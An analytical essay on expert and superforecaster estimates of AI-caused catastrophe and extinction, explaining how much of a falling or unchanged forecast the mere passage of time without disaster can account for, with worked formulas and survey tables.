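Since the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has collected monthly forecasts from AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In the ninth wave, from May 19 to June 10, 2026, the institute asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median forecasts for two scenarios, a slow one in which AI is only a capable assistant to human workers and a rapid one in which AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030.

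The institute gives no earlier answers from the panel to compare these with, but it had asked almost the same question, without the scenarios, in its 2022 tournament. The institute and the researcher Rose Hadshar list the medians of the 30 AI experts and 88 superforecasters who answered then:

| Who answered | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
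| Experts, 2026, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The experts' figure for 2100 is lower in 2026 than in 2022, even if progress is rapid. If progress is rapid, their 2026 figure for 2030 is nearly three times the 2022 figure, although much less time remained. The two groups of experts were different, so neither difference shows that anyone changed their mind. About 42% of all the experts in the 2022 tournament had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated extinction as a priority.

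The panel has repeated one question, about how much AI will matter by 2040. Forecasters answer on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which 7 is a technology of the decade (such as credit cards), 8 is a technology of the century (such as electricity), and 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers that 264 experts and superforecasters gave in the summer of 2025 with those they gave in April and May 2026. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

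This was a rise in expected impact, and a very beneficial technology could score as highly as a lethal one. In the spring of 2026, 57.5% of the experts thought AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be positive. But in the next wave, experts thought a catastrophe by 2100 was five times as likely if progress is rapid, so it would be a little surprising if people who had come to expect a larger impact from AI had also become less worried about it.

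The longest series comes from the research group AI Impacts, where Katja Grace has led surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The questions have stayed almost identical, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The 2022 survey had 738 respondents, drawn from authors at two leading conferences, and the 2023 survey had 2,778, drawn from six publication venues. In every survey up to 2023, the median chance of human extinction or something similarly bad was at least 5%. In 2023 it was 5% on three versions of the question and 10% on a fourth. The median for an extremely bad outcome was the same in 2023 as in 2016.

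People who work on the problem give higher figures. In February 2026, 59 people at a meeting of leaders in AI safety and existential risk gave a median of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%. There is no earlier figure from the same people. The median equals the concerned group's starting median in the institute's 2023 study, but that study's question left out disempowerment. One of the 59 put the chance of extinction alone below 10%.

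The clearest change in one author's forecast is also a rise, from 3.38% to 17.42% in August 2026, though mostly because the author decided to defer less to other people and to the past.

### How to test a fall

A reader who finds a falling series can check how much of it survival could account for.

1. Check that the same people answered both times, and that the question covered the same outcome by the same calendar date.
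2. Work out the elapsed hazard that survival would need to produce the whole fall, H = (p0 − p1)/(1 − p1).
3. Compare that with the risk the same people stated, before the fall, for the time between the two answers. If they stated a risk only for some longer period, use it as a ceiling.
4. Put the hazard they stated into H(1 − p0)/(1 − H) to get the part of the fall that survival explains, and look for other causes of the rest.

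Besides survival, there are four common explanations for a reported decline in p(doom). Forecasters may worry less because of good news about AI itself or about how people are handling it. A panel's figures can fall because worried members leave or calmer ones join. People may imitate others whose judgment they respect. A change in the wording of a question can change the answers even if nobody has changed their mind.

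These causes can easily have a larger effect than survival. Suppose a panel has five members at 40% and five at 10%, for an average of 25%. If two of the members at 40% lose interest and leave, the average drops to 21.3%. For survival alone to produce the same drop, the elapsed hazard would have to be 4.8%. According to a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, 19% of the superforecasters and 51% of the experts dropped out of the 2022 tournament. Another commenter pointed to an experiment in which members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when researchers asked for odds instead of percentages.

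The apparent fall in experts' estimates from 12% in 2022 to 10% in 2026 fails the first check, because the experts and the question both changed. It would also fail the third, because survival could explain the fall only if the elapsed hazard were 2.2%, and the 2022 experts put the entire risk up to 2030 at 0.35%.

### From 25% to 20% in two months

The concerned group passes the first check. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, report the forecasts that its 11 members made at the beginning and end of a project that ran from April 1 to May 31, 2023. The question each time was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That meant either extinction or a collapse so deep that for at least a million years the world's population stayed below one million or its yearly output below $1 trillion. The median was 25% at the start and 20% at the end,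 so survival would need an elapsed hazard of

H = (0.25 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 6.25%

The group would have had to start the project believing that AI had a one-in-sixteen chance of causing such a catastrophe before the end of May. That is a quarter of the total risk it saw between 2023 and 2100. If the risk had continued at the same rate, it would have reached 32% over a full year, more than the group gave for the rest of the century.

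The researchers didn't ask for the chance of extinction within two months, but they asked about a much smaller disaster. The group's median forecast was a 17% chance that, at some time before 2030, an AI system would kill more than 10,000 people or do more than $10 billion of damage within three days. AI could hardly wipe out humanity without doing at least that much, so the 17% can serve as a ceiling for the risk of extinction before 2030. If that risk was spread evenly, about 0.4 percentage points of it fell within the two-month project. The table compares this ceiling with two other guesses about when the group expected the danger. One of them uses 2045, the group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future.

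| Assumption about the danger | H over the two months | Fall that survival explains |
|---|---|---|
| The 25% is spread evenly up to 2100 | 0.05% | 0.04 points |
| The 25% is spread evenly up to 2045 | 0.19% | 0.14 points |
| Extinction before 2030 is as likely as the smaller disaster | 0.42% | 0.3 points |
| Survival explains everything | 6.25% | 5 points |

Even on the most generous assumption that fits the group's own forecasts, survival accounts for about a sixteenth of the fall. A participant who expected disaster within weeks would be an exception, but nobody in the group gave a reason of that kind. Six of the 11 lowered their estimates, none raised them, and five of the six explained why. For five of the six, the changes they reported and the elapsed hazards these would need were:

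| Change | H needed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 60% to 30% | 42.9% | Public concern had made a slowdown or coordination more likely |
| 25% to 20% | 6.3% | People were taking the risk more seriously than expected |
| 22.9% to 17.5% | 6.5% | The extinction of other human species was a less bleak precedent than it had seemed |
| 21% to 18% | 3.7% | Europe and the United States now seemed likely to pass useful regulation |
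| 4% to 2.4% | 1.6% | None given |

The sixth person had come to put more weight on AI takeovers that don't immediately kill everyone, such as one in which AI systems keep people alive to trade with distant aliens. That participant may have been no less afraid of AI than before, since some of the fear had shifted to outcomes the question didn't cover.

Three of the six were responding to politics. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March, and by the end of May many of the field's leading figures had signed a public warning about extinction. This was real news, because governments and the public could have ignored GPT-4, and the same people would then presumably have become more worried. The Forecasting Research Institute notes in its summary that many participants did not attribute their changes to arguments they heard during the project, so the fall is also poor evidence that the sceptics persuaded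 them.

### Why the sceptics' estimate rose

Over the same two months, the sceptics' median rose slightly, from 0.10% to 0.12%. Survival can't explain a rise on average, but the reasons the sceptics gave show some of what moves these estimates. One person had typed one in ten million instead of one in a million, and corrected it. Another doubled an estimate because most people's were higher, citing the wisdom of crowds. A third raised an estimate after noticing that the definition included a collapse before 2100 that led to extinction later, then partly reversed the increase after working out how few people could be left alive in a world economy of less than $1 trillion.

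A fourth sceptic, who had started at 0.000001%, discovered the rule about expected evidence during a call. The sceptic saw about a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change the forecast, almost certainly upwards. An estimate that low has almost no room to fall, so an even chance of a rise is consistent only if the rise would, on average, no more than double it. The sceptic concluded that the forecast was probably too low and decided to multiply it by ten, which was reasonable even though there had been no news about AI.

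Imitation could matter more over the coming years. The researchers asked the concerned group what its estimate would be if, by 2030, at least three of five well-known alignment researchers said they had halved their estimates of existential catastrophe by 2100. The group's median would then be 6%, compared with about 32% if this didn't happen. Yet survival alone could halve some of those researchers' estimates. An alignment researcher who started at 20%, with 11.1 percentage points of that risk falling before 2030, would be at 10% in 2030 without having learned anything reassuring about AI. A forecaster who lowered their own estimate in response, and lowered it again for having survived until 2030, would be counting the same safe years twice.

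### What a median can hide

The concerned group had 11 members, so its median was the sixth-highest estimate. The same person ranked sixth at the beginning and the end, and went from 25% to 20% because people were taking the risk more seriously than expected. That one revision accounts for the whole fall in the median, which would have stayed at 25% without it, even though five others lowered their estimates.

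The mean is a better guide here than the median. The survival formula applies to each forecaster separately, and the expected fall in a group's mean is the average of its members' expected falls, which isn't generally true of medians. Suppose three forecasters are at 10%, 20% and 60%, and only the most worried one sees any danger before the next recording, with an elapsed hazard of 30%. If they survive, that forecaster should drop to 42.9%, which lowers the group's mean from 30% to 24.3% but leaves its median at 20%. The reported mean fell from 28.4% to 23.8%. For survival alone to explain that fall, the elapsed hazard would have to be 6.0% if everyone had the same estimate, so using the mean doesn't change the conclusion.

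The median estimates for 2030 and 2100 may also come from different experts, in which case the difference between them may not match any one person's beliefs. The test would work best with each person's estimates for both dates. Medians alone give rough results, but the gap between 0.4% and 6.25% is large enough to allow for considerable error.

### Falls to expect by 2030 and 2050

The formula can also predict how far estimates should fall if nothing happens. Here are the medians from 2022 and 2026, treated as if each set belonged to one consistent forecaster:

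| Forecast for 2100 | When asked | If it hasn't happened by 2030 | If it hasn't happened by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, experts in 2026, rapid progress | 10% | 9.1% | 5.3% |
| AI catastrophe, experts in 2026, slow progress | 2% | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters in 2022 | 2.13% | 2.12% | 1.41% |
| Extinction by AI, experts in 2022 | 3% | 2.98% | 1.92% |
| Extinction by AI, superforecasters in 2022 | 0.38% | 0.38% | 0.35% |

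Survival should barely change these forecasts by 2030. Experts in 2022 gave a 0.02% chance of extinction by AI before 2030, so surviving until then should lower their estimate for 2100 by about 0.02 percentage points, which is too little for any survey to detect. If a later wave finds that experts in a world of rapid progress have gone from 10% to 5% by 2030, survival could explain the whole drop only if the chance of extinction in the intervening years had been 5.3%, more than five times what they gave. By 2050 the effect is large enough that anyone comparing estimates a generation apart will have to allow for it.

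Even where survival has some effect, other news will usually have a larger one. A forecaster who adopts the experts' 2026 figures and thinks slow and rapid progress equally likely would put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 6%. If none happens by 2030, that estimate should fall to 5.5% on average. But by then the forecaster will also know how fast AI has progressed, so their estimate will be either 9.1% or 1.9%. Survival lowers the average by half a point, while learning the speed of progress moves the estimate by three or four points.

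If a catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity, about nine in ten forecasters would survive, and they would put the probability of such a catastrophe at 100%. The catastrophe estimates in the table fall only because the reader has assumed that no catastrophe has happened.

The effect is much easier to see with a smaller disaster. In the ninth wave, experts gave a median of 62% for an event before the end of 2050 in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. If such an event occurs, they thought it 50% likely to come by 2035, which puts the chance by that date at about 31%. If 2035 passes without one, their estimate for 2050 should therefore fall to about 45%, a drop of 17 points without any improvement in safety. Nearly everyone would survive such an event, so the institute could record either outcome and find out whether forecasters make this adjustment correctly.

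### Estimates that stay level

A series of forecasts that doesn't fall can also reflect new information. Suppose a forecaster puts extinction by 2100 at 30% and the elapsed hazard is 2%. In 1,000 histories, 20 end in extinction before the next recording, 280 end in extinction later and 700 are safe. Forecasts in the 980 surviving histories should average 280/980, or 28.6%. If the forecaster still says 30%, something must have raised the estimate enough to offset the drop expected from survival.

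It wouldn't take much. The odds of extinction have fallen from 300:700 to 280:700, so the forecaster needs evidence that is 300/280, or 1.07, times as probable if humanity is heading for extinction as it is if humanity is safe. In general the likelihood ratio is p0/(p0 − H). For a forecaster who stays at 30%:

| Elapsed hazard | Average estimate among survivors | Likelihood ratio needed to stay at 30% |
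|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 29.9% | 1.003 |
| 2% | 28.6% | 1.07 |
| 10% | 22.2% | 1.5 |
| 20% | 12.5% | 3 |

An unchanged 30% therefore reflects mildly bad news if the forecaster had put the chance of extinction in the meantime at 2%, and seriously bad news if they had put it at 20%. Mildly bad news can add up over several years. Someone who repeats 30% every year for five years, while putting the chance of extinction in each coming year at 2%, has in effect received evidence favouring extinction by a total of 1.4 to 1.

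This reading assumes that the forecaster has reconsidered the question and still has the same final date in mind. Many people who repeat a number have not reconsidered it and are not thinking of the same date. They may round 28.6% to 30%, or repeat their last answer from memory. If someone always answers for "the next 50 years", a repeated number need not be bad news. To tell these cases apart, an interviewer would need to ask what final date the forecaster has in mind and how likely extinction is before the next interview.

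The unchanged median of 5% in the 2016 and 2023 surveys of AI researchers shows very little. One version of the question asks about the next hundred years, a period that moves forward with each survey, and other versions set no deadline. The respondents also changed, and many seem to choose exactly 5%. AI Impacts considered the case in which the least worried people were the ones who quit or skipped questions in 2023. The true medians would then be at the 47.5th and 45th percentiles of the recorded answers, which are both still 5%. With so many identical answers in the middle, a few researchers could lower their estimates to 4.9% because they had survived, and the median would not move.
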